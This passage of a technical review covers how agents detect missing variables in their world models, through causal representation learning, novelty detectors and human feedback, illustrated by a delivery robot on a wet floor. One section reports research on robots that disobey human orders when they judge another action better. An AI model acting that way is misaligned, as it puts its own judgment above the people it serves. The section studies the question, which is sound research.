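The assumption that one image determines every variable is strong, since a robot's camera doesn't show what is behind the robot. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao et al., 2024) allows several simultaneous views that each depend on only some of the variables. It proves that a learner can identify the information shared by a set of views. If one camera shows the floor and the door, and another shows the floor and the lift, the learner can separate the floor from the rest. Variables that always appear in the same views may remain mixed together.

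*A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning* (Xu et al., 2024) describes a method that does not need simultaneous views. Suppose the door is out of sight in some images. A model that uses x and y needs only x to describe those images, but a model that uses a and b still needs both. Preferring the model that needs fewer numbers per image therefore favours the true variables. The paper's proofs cover observations that are linear functions of the variables, and piecewise linear functions if the variables are normally distributed.

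These results help with a variable that is sometimes out of view, but not with one that no image ever shows. If wetness leaves no shine, BISCUIT can't represent it, however many spare numbers its network has, because the network calculates those numbers from one image at a time. Lippe and colleagues extend their theorem to predictions that use several earlier steps. This would let the robot take recent slips into account but would not add a variable for wetness.

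What BISCUIT learns instead depends on what the hidden variable affects. If wetness affects only how far the robot slides, and the floor's wetness at each step is independent of earlier steps, BISCUIT could still recover the visible variables. But its fit would give no sign that a variable is missing, and neither would the tests on the robot's history.

The result is worse if the wet floor also makes a parcel slide off the robot. Suppose the robot slides a distance u = h + e₁ and the parcel slides v = h + e₂, where h is the effect of the floor and e₁ and e₂ are independent errors with equal variance. The shared h makes u and v correlated, but if everything is normally distributed, their sum and difference are independent. A model with variables for the sum and the difference would fit passive data perfectly, even though neither variable describes a real object and the model has no variable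 for wetness.

If the robot could also push the parcel without moving itself, and move itself without the parcel, the sum and the difference would no longer fit the on/off switches. The best available model would then fit imperfectly, which could be a warning sign. But an engineer couldn't detect this from the training score alone, because nobody knows how high the score would have been if the assumptions were true. The engineer would have to check separately whether the prediction errors for different variables are correlated, or test whether the learned variables have the Markov property.

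The theorem doesn't guarantee that BISCUIT will separate a visible variable from the others if the robot can't affect that variable. For example, a robot without a dryer might see the shine on the floor, but the switch for wetness would always be off.

### Discovering variables through experiments

An agent can also compare the results of experiments to look for variables that no single image shows. *Causal Curiosity* (2020) describes an agent that works in many environments that differ in hidden properties, such as gravity and friction. It learns a behaviour whose outcome divides the environments into two groups, for example by gravity. Within each group, where gravity is now roughly the same, it looks for another behaviour that reveals a second property, and so on. A delivery robot could sort buildings by how far it slides when it brakes, even if their floors look identical. Each property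 has to stay constant long enough for the agent to test it. The number of experiments also doubles with each new property, so ten properties would require 1,024 experiments at the last level.

*How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes a simpler agent that infers hidden variables by learning which experiments' outcomes predict the outcomes of others. The agent receives one of 27 objects at a time and perceives only a number from 1 to 27. It chooses one of six experiments, predicts which of three outcomes will occur, and earns a reward if it is right. Each object has one of three masses, three sizes and three electric charges, but the agent isn't told that these properties exist. Each property determines the outcomes of two experiments. Mass, for example, determines both how far an object stretches a spring and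 what happens when something hits it.

The agent's memory has three layers, with 27 objects, nine blank labels and 18 predictions. To make a prediction, it moves at random from the object to a label and then from the label to a prediction. The probability of moving from point i to point j is

P(j | i) = hᵢⱼ / Σₖ hᵢₖ

where every connection starts with a weight h of 1. When a prediction is correct, the agent strengthens the two connections it used. Weights also decay towards 1, so that unused connections fade. A "boredom" rule stops the agent from repeating an experiment on an object once it strongly favours one outcome, which pushes it to try the others.

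Since there are only nine labels, objects have to share them, and the agent does best when objects with the same value of some property share a label. If it learns to use one label for all heavy objects, that label leads to the right predictions in both experiments that depend on mass. Experiments that depend on charge use a different set of labels, so an observer can count the hidden variables by grouping the experiments that rely on the same labels.

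After five million rounds of training, the agents predicted outcomes correctly at least 90% of the time. Across 20 agents, the estimated number of hidden variables averaged 3.00, and the estimated number of experiments per variable averaged 2.05. The true values were 3 and 2.

The labels also helped the agents predict results they had never seen. For example, an agent that has learned that an object is heavy by hitting it can predict how far the object will stretch a spring. *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* (Eva, Ried and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the work, describes a test in which agents received no feedback on one combination of object and experiment. They still predicted its outcome correctly 69% of the time on average, although this varied widely between agents. Agents without the middle layer learned the other combinations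 in only 10,000 rounds, but they guessed at random on the new one and were right a third of the time.

This demonstrates well how an agent can form a concept, but it is less relevant to an incomplete world model than it seems. The object's number determines the outcome of every experiment, so the agent already has all the information it needs and only has to organise it. If an object's charge leaked away overnight, the same number would lead to different outcomes, and the agent would have no way to represent the reason. Ried and colleagues also chose nine labels because that is the true number of variables multiplied by the number of values each can take. They report that extra labels only slightly slowed learning in preliminary tests, while too few were a serious obstacle.

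### Using language models to name variables

Neither BISCUIT nor Ried's agent attaches meanings to its variables, so the robot still couldn't ask the caretaker about the floor. *Discovery of the Hidden World with Large Language Models* (Liu et al., 2024) introduces COAT, a system that uses a language model to propose named variables. COAT starts with unstructured data, such as product reviews, and an outcome to explain, such as the ratings. The language model suggests factors that might matter and scores each review on them. A statistical method such as FCI then tests which factors are related to the outcome, and COAT uses the cases that these factors explain poorly to prompt the language model for more. For the delivery robot, the data might be the caretaker's daily notes.

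COAT can test its suggestions because it can measure them in the text. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Latent Variable Discovery Based on Multi-Agent Collaboration*, try to name variables that have no measurements at all. Their system, TLVD, first uses an existing algorithm to find where hidden variables belong in a causal graph. Such algorithms rely on patterns in the correlations between measured variables. If one hidden variable is the only link between four measured ones, and all effects are linear, the covariances satisfy

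cov(1,2) × cov(3,4) = cov(1,3) × cov(2,4) = cov(1,4) × cov(2,3)

This holds because each covariance equals the hidden variable's variance multiplied by its effects on the two measured variables, so all three products contain the same factors. The pattern suggests that a hidden variable affects these measurements, but it doesn't show what that variable is.

TLVD then gives the names of the neighbouring variables to two language models, and each suggests what the hidden variable might be. A third model combines their answers with evidence from sources such as Wikipedia, research papers and medical databases.

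Du and colleagues tested the system on hospital data about lung cancer screening and pain after surgery. The data came with no list of true hidden variables, so five medical experts judged the system's suggestions and the evidence for them, and Du and colleagues treated the experts' consensus as the truth. By that standard, the system named 75% to 83% of the hidden variables correctly, while the best competing system on each dataset named 47% to 55%. These scores measure how plausible the names seemed to experts. The experiments do not establish that the named variables caused the patterns in the data.

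On two public datasets about multitasking and teacher burnout, TLVD's accuracy was 50% and 58%. The best competing systems scored 50% and 56%, so TLVD's large advantage on the hospital data did not carry over. Even on the hospital data, TLVD found genuine support for only 33% to 45% of the causal links that involved a hidden variable.

A proposed name is most useful when someone can measure the variable. If a language model generated "wet floors" as a possible explanation for the robot's slips, an engineer could install a moisture sensor for a few weeks and check whether its readings predict slips when speed and load are the same.

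## Does novelty detection notice a new causal factor?

Novelty detection concerns variables that start to matter later, whereas the methods so far look for variables that already affect the agent's data. In the dry building described earlier, 90% of the delivery robot's crossings succeeded until a caretaker started mopping. If the floor now stays wet, the success rate drops to 30%, and the robot can notice that its world model's predictions have become worse. Current detectors often catch large changes like this, but they are much worse at telling a new cause from a worn tyre or a faulty sensor.

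### Adding up the evidence from slips

A single slip proves little, because one crossing in ten ended in a slip on the dry floor too. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence over time. After each crossing, the robot updates a score:

new score = max(0, old score + ln[P(outcome | wet) / P(outcome | dry)])

A slip is seven times as probable on the wet floor (0.7 against 0.1), so it adds ln 7, or about 1.95, to the score. A success is a third as probable (0.3 against 0.9), so it subtracts ln 3, or about 1.10. The score can't fall below zero, so a long run of successes before the change doesn't delay the alarm.

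On the dry floor, the score falls by 0.79 per crossing on average, which keeps it near zero. On the wet floor, it rises by an average of 0.7 × 1.95 − 0.3 × 1.10, or about 1.03, per crossing. A robot that raises an alarm when the score reaches ln 1000, or about 6.9, will typically raise it after about seven wet crossings, five of which end in a slip. On a dry floor, this threshold produces a false alarm less than once per thousand crossings on average.

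The detection delay is this short because the test assumes that the success rate on the wet floor is 0.3. A robot that has never crossed a wet floor wouldn't know this. A more general version of the test uses only prediction errors:

new score = max(0, old score + error − usual error − slack)

The slack keeps small fluctuations from adding up. If the error is 1 for a slip and 0 for a success, the usual error is 0.1, and the first test is equivalent to this one with a slack of 0.26 and an alarm threshold of 2.27. With that slack, the score rises on average only if more than 36% of crossings end in a slip. If the floor is merely damp and 25% do, the alarm goes off only after an unlucky run. With a smaller slack, the robot would detect the damp floor sooner but raise more false alarms on the dry one, so choosing the slack means guessing how large the change will be.

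Both versions detect only changes. If the floor had been wet half the time during training, the usual error would be 0.4, and the caretaker's normal mopping would not count as novelty. The robot would need the history tests described earlier to notice the mopping.

### Surprise in a world model

Slips are easy to count, but a robot with a camera also needs a way to measure how badly it predicted an image. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, use quantities that some world models already calculate. Most of their experiments use DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model from images and trains its policy inside that model. At each step, DreamerV2 has an image x, a summary h of its history, and an internal code z for the current situation. It predicts z from its history, then revises the prediction using the image. Bayesian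 surprise measures the size of that revision as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

surprise = KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

An agent could raise an alarm whenever surprise exceeds a fixed threshold, but its designers would have to choose the threshold without knowing what the novelty will be. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid this by also running the model with an empty history, h₀. They treat a step as normal if

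KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

The left side is the surprise, or how much the image changes the prediction of a model with memory of its past. The right side is how much the image helps a model without memory. In a familiar environment, the model with memory can already predict most of the next image from the past, so the left side should be smaller.

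For example, suppose z records only whether the robot is rolling or sliding. Given the robot's history, rolling is 90% probable. Without the history, rolling and sliding are equally probable before the image arrives, and whichever of them the image shows is 99% probable afterwards. If the image shows rolling, Bayes' rule gives a surprise of 0.10 and a right side of 0.68, so the step is normal. If it shows sliding, the surprise is 1.83 and the right side is 0.30, so the robot flags the step as novel.

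In this example, the robot would also flag the occasional slips that are normal on a dry floor. The inequality applies to each step separately, so it works best in environments that are usually predictable. Where outcomes are partly random, the robot would have to notice that flags have become more frequent, for example with a cumulative-sum test.

The argument for the inequality is that training pushes surprise towards zero in familiar situations. If surprise were exactly zero and the model matched the true probabilities, the inequality would require only that the image, on average, makes a model without history more accurate. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the result as a useful approximation that isn't guaranteed to hold. The inequality can fail even in a familiar environment because KL divergence doesn't behave like an ordinary distance. It also fails early in training, when the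 agent hasn't yet learned to predict from its history and flags everything.

### Testing the inequality

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in three sets of environments: MiniGrid, which has small rooms with doors and keys; Atari video games; and DeepMind Control, which simulates walking and balancing robots. They then changed the environments without retraining the agents. They mainly compared the inequality with the Recurrent Implicit Quantile Network (RIQN), a detector that uses several neural networks to predict each sensor reading and applies a cumulative-sum test to the errors. They tuned RIQN's settings for each environment, while the inequality has no settings to tune.

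The inequality's false alarm rate was at most 1% in every environment. RIQN's was between 17% and 43% in the Atari games, 52% in MiniGrid and about 28% on average in DeepMind Control. Detection delays varied much more. The table gives some of them, along with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a random step after the change higher than a random step before it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

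| Change | Delay, inequality | AUC, inequality | Delay, RIQN | AUC, RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars become invisible (Freeway) | under 0.01 steps | over 0.99 | 2.9 steps | 0.94 |
| Gravity increases (Seaquest) | 46 steps | 0.95 | 157 steps | 0.39 |
| One arm stops working (Boxing) | 53 steps | 0.71 | 348 steps | 0.51 |
| Friction rises sharply (Walker) | 5.9 steps | over 0.99 | 13.6 steps | 0.72 |
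| Pole becomes heavier (Cartpole) | 52 steps | 0.80 | 6.2 steps | 0.92 |
| Joints become slightly stiffer (Quadruped) | 90 steps | 0.51 | 94 steps | 0.43 |

The inequality detected visual changes almost immediately. It generally took longer to detect changes that affect only motion, and for the stiffer joints it did no better than guessing. RIQN detected the heavier pole faster, but its short delay is less impressive because it also raised false alarms. A detector that raised alarms at random on a quarter of all steps would have an average delay of only three steps.

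Another experiment showed that an agent can mistake its own lack of exploration for novelty. The agent had learned to walk from the left of a room, through a door, to a goal on the right. Zollicoffer and colleagues then disabled the goal and counted only contact with the disabled goal as novel. The agent often flagged the view back through the door instead. That view had always been there, but the agent had no reason to look at it during training. The inequality classified 49% of steps correctly, which rose to 91% after they trained the agent from both sides of the room.

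An agent's uncertainty about what to do, measured by the spread of probability over its possible actions, was only weakly related to surprise. Its confidence in its next action is therefore a poor substitute for a novelty detector.

### Harder benchmarks

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, introduced RIQN and a benchmark of seven simulated environments. Partway through each run, they added either a sensor fault, such as noise or a reading stuck at zero, or a physical change, such as wind or stronger gravity. Averaged over four kinds of prediction model, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults but only 0.77 to 0.83 for physical changes. Alarms came about five to seven steps after the change, but false alarms occurred on roughly 10% of normal steps. Danesh and Fern wrote that this rate would have to fall by orders of magnitude.

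Most of these changes affect individual readings. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that many real faults are correlated over time, as when dust on a camera lens distorts successive images in the same way. They trained agents in environments with independent random errors, then made the errors carry over between steps without making them larger. In the lobby, this would be like a floor whose condition used to vary independently between crossings but now persists from one to the next. The robot would slip as often as before, but its slips would come in runs.

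A leading detector at the time, PEDM (Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model), predicts the next state from the current state and action. Its average AUC was 0.59 when the correlated errors affected what the agent observed, and 0.57 when they affected the environment itself. Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations), calculates 794 statistics for the last ten readings of each sensor and checks whether the combination is unusual. It had the highest AUC in 28 of 30 such tests. They also combined DEXTER with a cumulative-sum test and set the alarm threshold so that only 1% of normal runs would trigger it, which requires no examples of novelty.

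PEDM was better than DEXTER at detecting severe physical changes. When a strong constant force acted on the cart in CartPole, PEDM with a cumulative-sum test detected the change after about one step, while DEXTER with the same kind of test did not detect it within the 200-step run. An agent may therefore need both kinds of detector.

### How far simple statistics go

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two. One is the average of the last ten readings. The other is the similarity between the latest reading and the nine before it:

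similarity = s × exp(−sum of squared differences / σ²)

where s and σ are settings. DEEDEE did at least as well as DEXTER in 7 of 12 tests with correlated errors in the observations, and better in 10 of 12 tests with correlated errors in the environment. Training took about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER.

Aljaafari and colleagues ask why two statistics that ignore the order of the earlier readings can detect a change in correlation over time. This is probably partly because correlated errors tend not to cancel out in an average the way independent errors do. If each error keeps 95% of the previous one, the average of ten errors varies about three times as widely as the average of ten independent errors of the same size. The correlation therefore makes unusually high or low averages more common, and DEEDEE can detect those.

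This is useful for anyone who needs an alarm that takes little compute, but it also suggests that the benchmarks contain few subtle causal changes. Aljaafari and colleagues wonder whether DEEDEE mainly detects that noise has appeared, whatever its type. DEEDEE does less well when the physics changes. In a simulated robot arm, PEDM had an AUC of at least 0.95 for four of five severe physical changes, while DEEDEE's was between 0.65 and 0.72. PEDM probably does better there because it predicts what each action should do.

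### Changes that remain hard to detect

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of change in LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. It compared each score after the change with the score at the same moment in a normal run. Earlier evaluations usually compared scores before and after the change within a run, which credits a detector whose score tends to rise as a run goes on. With this before-and-after method, one detector had an AUC of 0.81 on runs in which nothing had changed. With the stricter comparison, its average AUC on real changes was only 0.54.

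The table covers six of the changes and shows which detector had the highest AUC for each. Each run lasted 334 steps after the change, and a run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

| Change | Best AUC | Average delay of that detector |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors become noisy | 0.999 | 0.1 steps |
| An engine control sticks | 0.919 | 45 steps |
| All movements become larger | 0.927 | 297 steps |
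| Movements gradually become larger | 0.869 | 326 steps |
| Observations arrive late | 0.697 | 323 steps |
| Movements become larger only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 steps |

PEDM had the highest AUC for the last four, but it often raised the alarm very late or never, because its alarm threshold was its highest score on normal validation data. When all movements became larger, a detector that uses simple statistics over a window of recent steps did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.90, and raised the alarm after 27 steps.

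Late observations are hard to detect because each delayed reading is plausible by itself and is wrong only in relation to the agent's recent actions and other readings. Changes that depend on the action can be as hard to detect. Suppose half of the delivery robot's crossings are fast, and a new floor surface cuts the success rate of fast crossings from 90% to 70% while raising that of slow crossings from 70% to 90%. The robot still succeeds 80% of the time overall, so only a detector that takes speed into account would detect the change. In OOD-RL-Bench, the detector based on window statistics had an AUC of 0.49 for the action-dependent change, and even PEDM would have to raise false alarms on 88% of normal steps to catch 95% of the changed ones.

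PEDM also detected large changes better than small ones. Its AUC was 0.93 when all movements became 2.2 times as large, but 0.61 when they became only 15% larger. The cumulative-sum detector had an average AUC of 0.50 across the nine changes, which shows that accumulating a signal doesn't help if the signal isn't informative. All these results come from one game and one trained policy, so the ranking of the detectors may not hold elsewhere.

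In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) tested a change much closer to the wet floor. They put socks on the rear wheels of a real model car to reduce its grip. The car began to spin out in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%. The world model's error in predicting how fast the car was turning rose sharply, but this barely raised its average error over all the variables it observes. For example, if one of twenty equally large errors grows fivefold, the average grows by only 20%. Their system also monitors errors in predicted reward, partly because errors in predicted observations do not show how a change affects the task.

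### Telling a new cause from other changes

An alarm shows that something no longer fits the model. To conclude there is a new cause, the robot would have to rule out an unusual input, a broken sensor and a changed parameter.

*Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that separately measures how badly it reconstructs the current image and how badly it predicts the next state. A strange-looking red carpet in the lobby that doesn't affect the robot's crossings should mostly increase the first error, while a wet floor that looks dry should increase only the second. But the agent adds the two errors to decide where to explore, and the sum doesn't distinguish the carpet from the wet floor. Zollicoffer and colleagues' inequality doesn't distinguish changes in appearance from changes in behavior either. In Freeway, it flagged cars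 that had turned black as quickly as cars that had stopped moving.

A broken sensor is easier to identify if the robot has others to compare it with. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that looks for the combination of sensors that produces the least surprise and ignores the rest. In a driving simulator, the agent continued to earn high rewards as up to five sensors failed. At least one sensor always worked in these tests, and the method assumes that a surprising sensor is faulty. On a newly wet floor, the wheel sensor that registers sliding might be both the most surprising and the most useful, and the robot would ignore it.

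A detector can respond to a real physical change without identifying what changed. In OOD-RL-Bench, the best detector of the stuck engine control measured only how unusual the spacecraft's states were and had no information about the engine. Mittag and colleagues warn against treating its success as a diagnosis, because it detected the unusual states rather than their cause.

Worn tyres and a wet floor are the hardest causes to tell apart. If worn tyres also reduced the robot's success rate from 90% to 30%, they would produce the same pattern of slips and the same cumulative-sum scores. In both cases, the robot could make its predictions accurate again by changing one number. A parameter that changes is a variable that the model treated as fixed, like the oxygen around the gas grill. Later observations can separate the two explanations, because the floor will dry but the tyres will stay worn.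 If the success rate returns to 90% and then falls again, a variable with two values predicts better than a single rate that the robot keeps re-estimating.

An agent that treats every alarm as a permanent change may never discover that the floor has two conditions. Domberg and Schildbach's system retrains only on data collected after the change, and *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) similarly describes an agent that discards outdated experience when it detects a change. This helps the model adapt, but it also removes the earlier crossings that the robot could compare with the later ones.

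## How can human feedback show an agent what its model lacks?

A caretaker could tell the delivery robot in one sentence whether it is slipping because of a wet floor or worn tyres. But the robot first has to notice that it needs help, then ask a question that makes sense to someone who sees more of the lobby than it does. Innes and Lascarides designed an agent that does both. It starts with only some of the variables that describe its environment and some of the actions it could take.

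An expert who knows the whole problem watches the agent and occasionally gives advice. In the experiments, the expert waits at least ten steps between pieces of advice. After that, it gives advice only if either a better action was available and the agent's rewards since the last advice have fallen short of the best possible by more than a set tolerance, or the current attempt has lasted more than 50 steps. The expert always names an action that would have been better than the one the agent took in the last step.

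This vagueness is deliberate. A full description of the situation might include dozens of variables unknown to the agent, while a description using only the variables it knows might be false, because the better action may depend on the others. By referring to a moment in time, the expert can say something true without knowing which variables the agent is aware of.

### Two pieces of advice that conflict

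One of the test problems, Coffee Robot, involves a robot that buys coffee at a café and brings it to its owner. It gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. Suppose the robot knows where it is and whether it has the coffee, but has no variable for rain. On Monday it leaves the office without the umbrella, and the expert says that fetching the umbrella would have been better. If x stands for everything the robot observed at that moment, and Q for the long-run reward of an action under the best policy, the robot can draw two conclusions:

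- In at least one state that looks like x, Q(umbrella) > Q(leave).
- In every state that looks like x, Q(umbrella) > Q(leave).

The first conclusion is true whatever the robot learns later, while the second is a default it acts on until something contradicts it. So on Tuesday it fetches the umbrella again, but the weather is dry, and the expert says leaving straight away would have been better. The default conclusions from the two days contradict each other. Since the expert is never wrong, the two moments must have differed in some way the robot doesn't represent. It asks which variable had different values at those two steps, and the expert answers "rain". The robot drops both defaults, keeps the weaker conclusions and adds rain to its model. Advice can also introduce new actions. If the robot hadn't known it could fetch an umbrella, it would have learned this from the expert on Monday.

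The same method would work in the lobby even if the floor's condition at one crossing were unrelated to its condition at the next, a case where every test on the robot's own history fails. An expert who can see the floor would recommend going slowly on some crossings and fast on others that look identical to the robot.

### Rewards that no function can fit

The agent also asks a question when the variables it knows can't explain its rewards, even if it has received no advice. Innes and Lascarides assume that the same state always gives the same reward. Suppose a delivery earns 0.9, plus 0.1 if the robot is dry, but the robot knows only whether its owner has coffee. Some deliveries then earn 1 and others 0.9, and no function of that one variable can produce both. The robot asks which variable outside its current reward function affects the reward, and learns that being wet does. It still doesn't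 know why it gets wet, but conflicting advice can later reveal the rain.

This method finds only variables that affect the reward directly. The delivery robot's reward depends on whether it slips, which it already records, so it would never see an unexplained reward and never ask about the floor. The method also needs exact rewards, because with even a little random noise, almost any two deliveries would seem to reveal a missing variable.

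### Turning old beliefs into new priors

Once the robot knows about rain, it has to work out what rain affects, but it has no record of past weather. It could estimate the missing values, which would require repeated passes through its whole history. It could also score models without rain on all its data and models with rain only on new data, but this tends to favour whichever model is scored on less data. Innes and Lascarides instead discard the old data and keep the beliefs the agent formed from them.

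For each variable, the agent has a probability for every possible set of direct causes. When it discovers rain, it splits each of these probabilities in two:

new P(old causes) = (1 − ρ) × old posterior

new P(old causes and rain) = ρ × old posterior

In the experiments, ρ was 0.1. If the robot was 80% sure that getting wet depended only on its location, it now gives 72% probability to location alone and 8% to location and rain together.

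The agent also uses imaginary observations from the old model, five in total in the experiments, to set its starting estimates of how strong each effect is. Suppose the robot used to get wet on 30% of its trips and is now considering a model in which only rain matters. It starts with 2.5 imaginary trips in rain and 2.5 in dry weather, with 30% of each ending wet. If it then gets wet on four real trips in the rain, its estimate for rainy weather rises to (0.75 + 4)/(2.5 + 4), or 73%. Four dry-weather trips without getting wet lower the other estimate to 0.75/6.5, or 12%. New data soon outweigh the old average, but it gives the robot something to plan with on the first day. The robot also keeps its old estimates of how good each situation is, as if rain made no difference, until new data change them. A later section covers general theories of awareness growth, which address when carrying beliefs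 over like this is justified.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Innes and Lascarides prove that, in the long run, the agent's average shortfall from the best policy falls within the expert's tolerance, however little the agent knew at the start. They assume that the expert knows the true problem, cooperates and never makes a mistake. The agent's initial list of variables may be incomplete but can't contain wrong ones, and the best policy must always reach an end state eventually. Every variable must also matter on its own, meaning that for each one there are two states that differ only in that variable and have different best actions.

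That last condition matters because any two moments in a real lobby differ in many ways, such as the time of day and the colour of the caretaker's shirt. The expert only has to name one difference, so a robot could receive many true but useless answers before the expert mentioned the floor. The theorem avoids this by assuming that the problem contains no irrelevant variables.

Coffee Robot has six yes-or-no variables and four actions. The agent started with one variable, whether its owner had coffee, and one action, moving. In 50 runs of 1,000 steps, it converged on the optimal policy faster than a version that started learning afresh after each discovery. When the expert's tolerance was 0.5 instead of 0.1, the agent typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, because its policy was already good enough for the expert to stay silent. The agent lost little reward as a result, but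 this shows that it may remain unaware of anything the expert considers too minor to mention.

The second problem, Factory, has 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action. The agent had to shape, paint and connect two parts, but it started with only one variable and four actions, as if connecting the parts were the only goal. Over 20 runs of 10,000 steps, it again converged on optimal behaviour, and the expert's tolerance had a larger effect on how fast it learned. The expert in these experiments was a program that knew the best policy, so the results are good evidence that the method works with a perfect adviser, but they don't show whether it works with a human one.

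### Predicting where the model is too coarse

People who don't want to answer a robot's questions may still be willing to stop it from making a mistake. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses such corrections to predict where an agent needs help. The agent learns in a simulator that lacks some feature of the real world. A state is a blind spot if the action the agent has learned for it would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent.

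Human feedback reveals blind spots only imperfectly. Suppose the floor by the street door is wet on 30% of crossings, and a supervisor stops the robot whenever it goes fast there on a wet floor. A single correction proves that this spot is a blind spot, but most crossings bring no correction, so a majority vote would usually call it safe. Even five crossings without a correction don't settle the matter. If a fifth of all spots are blind spots like this one, the probability that it is one is still

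0.2 × 0.7⁵ / (0.2 × 0.7⁵ + 0.8) ≈ 4%

Demonstrations cause the opposite problem, because a person who acts differently from the robot may have chosen another acceptable action. The method therefore estimates how common blind spots are and how reliable the feedback is, and from these infers which of the visited states are blind spots. A random forest then predicts which of the states without feedback are blind spots.

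Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on two games with simulated supervisors. In one, based on FlappyBird, the agent should fly low near copper pipes but can't tell them from steel ones. The table shows the results when the agent asked for help in the states it predicted to be blind spots. This supervisor was lenient and objected only to the more serious mistakes.

| How the agent decides when to ask | Reward | How often it asks |
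|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Trained on demonstrations, counting every difference as a mistake | −186 | 23% |
| Trained on demonstrations, after the supervisor reviewed the differences | −373 | 5% |
| Trained on corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

Reviewing the demonstrations made the agent do worse than if it had never asked. The demonstrator flew low from the beginning, but the supervisor judged that flying higher was still acceptable at that stage. The agent therefore flew high without asking and reached dangerous positions that no demonstration had covered. Corrections worked better because they came from situations the agent got itself into, but the agent still earned much less than if it had always asked.

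The method assumes that blind spots are related to something the agent records. In the other game, Catcher, the agent catches falling fruit and can't recognise bad fruit, but bad fruit falls only on the right side of the screen. If the caretaker sometimes mops the whole lobby, every spot is a blind spot, and the robot learns only that it can't trust itself anywhere. It also never learns that the missing variable is wetness.

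### Orders that the robot would refuse

A robot can also have an incomplete model of what people want. Researchers often represent a person's preferences as a weighted sum of features, such as travel time and distance from a laptop, and have the robot infer the weights from the person's behavior. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers the weights from a person's orders and may disobey if it estimates that another action would be better for them. If its model includes the right features, the robot can do better than one that always obeys, because people sometimes give poor orders. If features are missing, it disobeys more often than it should and may do worse than an obedient robot.

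Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel through the lobby in one minute, along a corridor in two or around the outside of the building in three. The only feature it uses to judge routes is travel time. A person orders it to take the corridor because the lobby is wet. The lobby is best for a fast delivery and the outside route is best for a slow one. No weight on travel time makes the corridor the single best choice, so the robot would refuse. If it also had a feature for the risk of slipping, the order would make sense.

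Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. They prove that if a robot uses the weights that make its orders most probable, within a limit on their size, it will always obey its first order if any weights make that order the best choice. In their experiment, the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, but checks for each one whether it would have obeyed had that order come first. If it would have refused more than a small share of them, it concludes that features are missing and continues to obey. In simulations with ten options per decision, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

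The test becomes weaker as the robot's list of features grows. With one feature and ten options, only the options with the highest and lowest values can be best, so an order based on an unrelated feature passes one time in five. With nine features and ten randomly generated options, every option is best under some set of weights. Every order then passes, so the robot can't discover that a tenth feature is missing.

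### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, measure how well a robot can explain what a person does. They assume that people usually choose paths with a low cost:

P(path | weights, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the path)

If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and if it is large, they nearly always choose the path with the lowest cost. Earlier methods fixed β in advance. Here, the robot estimates β together with the weights and treats a low value as a sign that it doesn't understand the person.

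For example, a robot carrying a cup assumes that the person wants either the shortest path or the path closest to the table. A third path curves around the person's body. Under each hypothesis, the preferred path has a cost of 0 and the other two each have a cost of 1. If the person demonstrates the path near the table, its probability under the table hypothesis is 0.91 with β = 3 and 0.33 with β = 0, so the robot favours β = 3. If the person demonstrates the third path, its probability under both hypotheses is 0.05 with β = 3 and 0.33 with β = 0, so the robot favours β = 0 and learns almost nothing about the weights.

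In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm that was holding a cup of coffee. The robot had a feature for a nearby laptop but none for the person's body. When people had to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right hypothesis. When they had to keep the cup away from their own body, its confidence was low for every hypothesis. From a different starting position, however, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident in the wrong hypothesis. A feature the robot has can therefore hide one it lacks, at least until the person gives more varied demonstrations.

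Twelve people then corrected a moving robot by pushing it. One version of the robot estimated its confidence, and the other learned from every push. When the relevant feature was missing, the version that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001). The two versions didn't differ significantly when the feature was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the version that estimated its confidence, but didn't rate it as better at completing the task. This is unsurprising, because ignoring a correction prevents new mistakes but doesn't fix the one the person was trying to correct.

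Low confidence can also come from a wrong model of how people behave. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's cost function favoured lowering it immediately. Their demonstrations therefore looked careless even though the robot had the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this problem from a missing feature.

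### Teaching the missing feature

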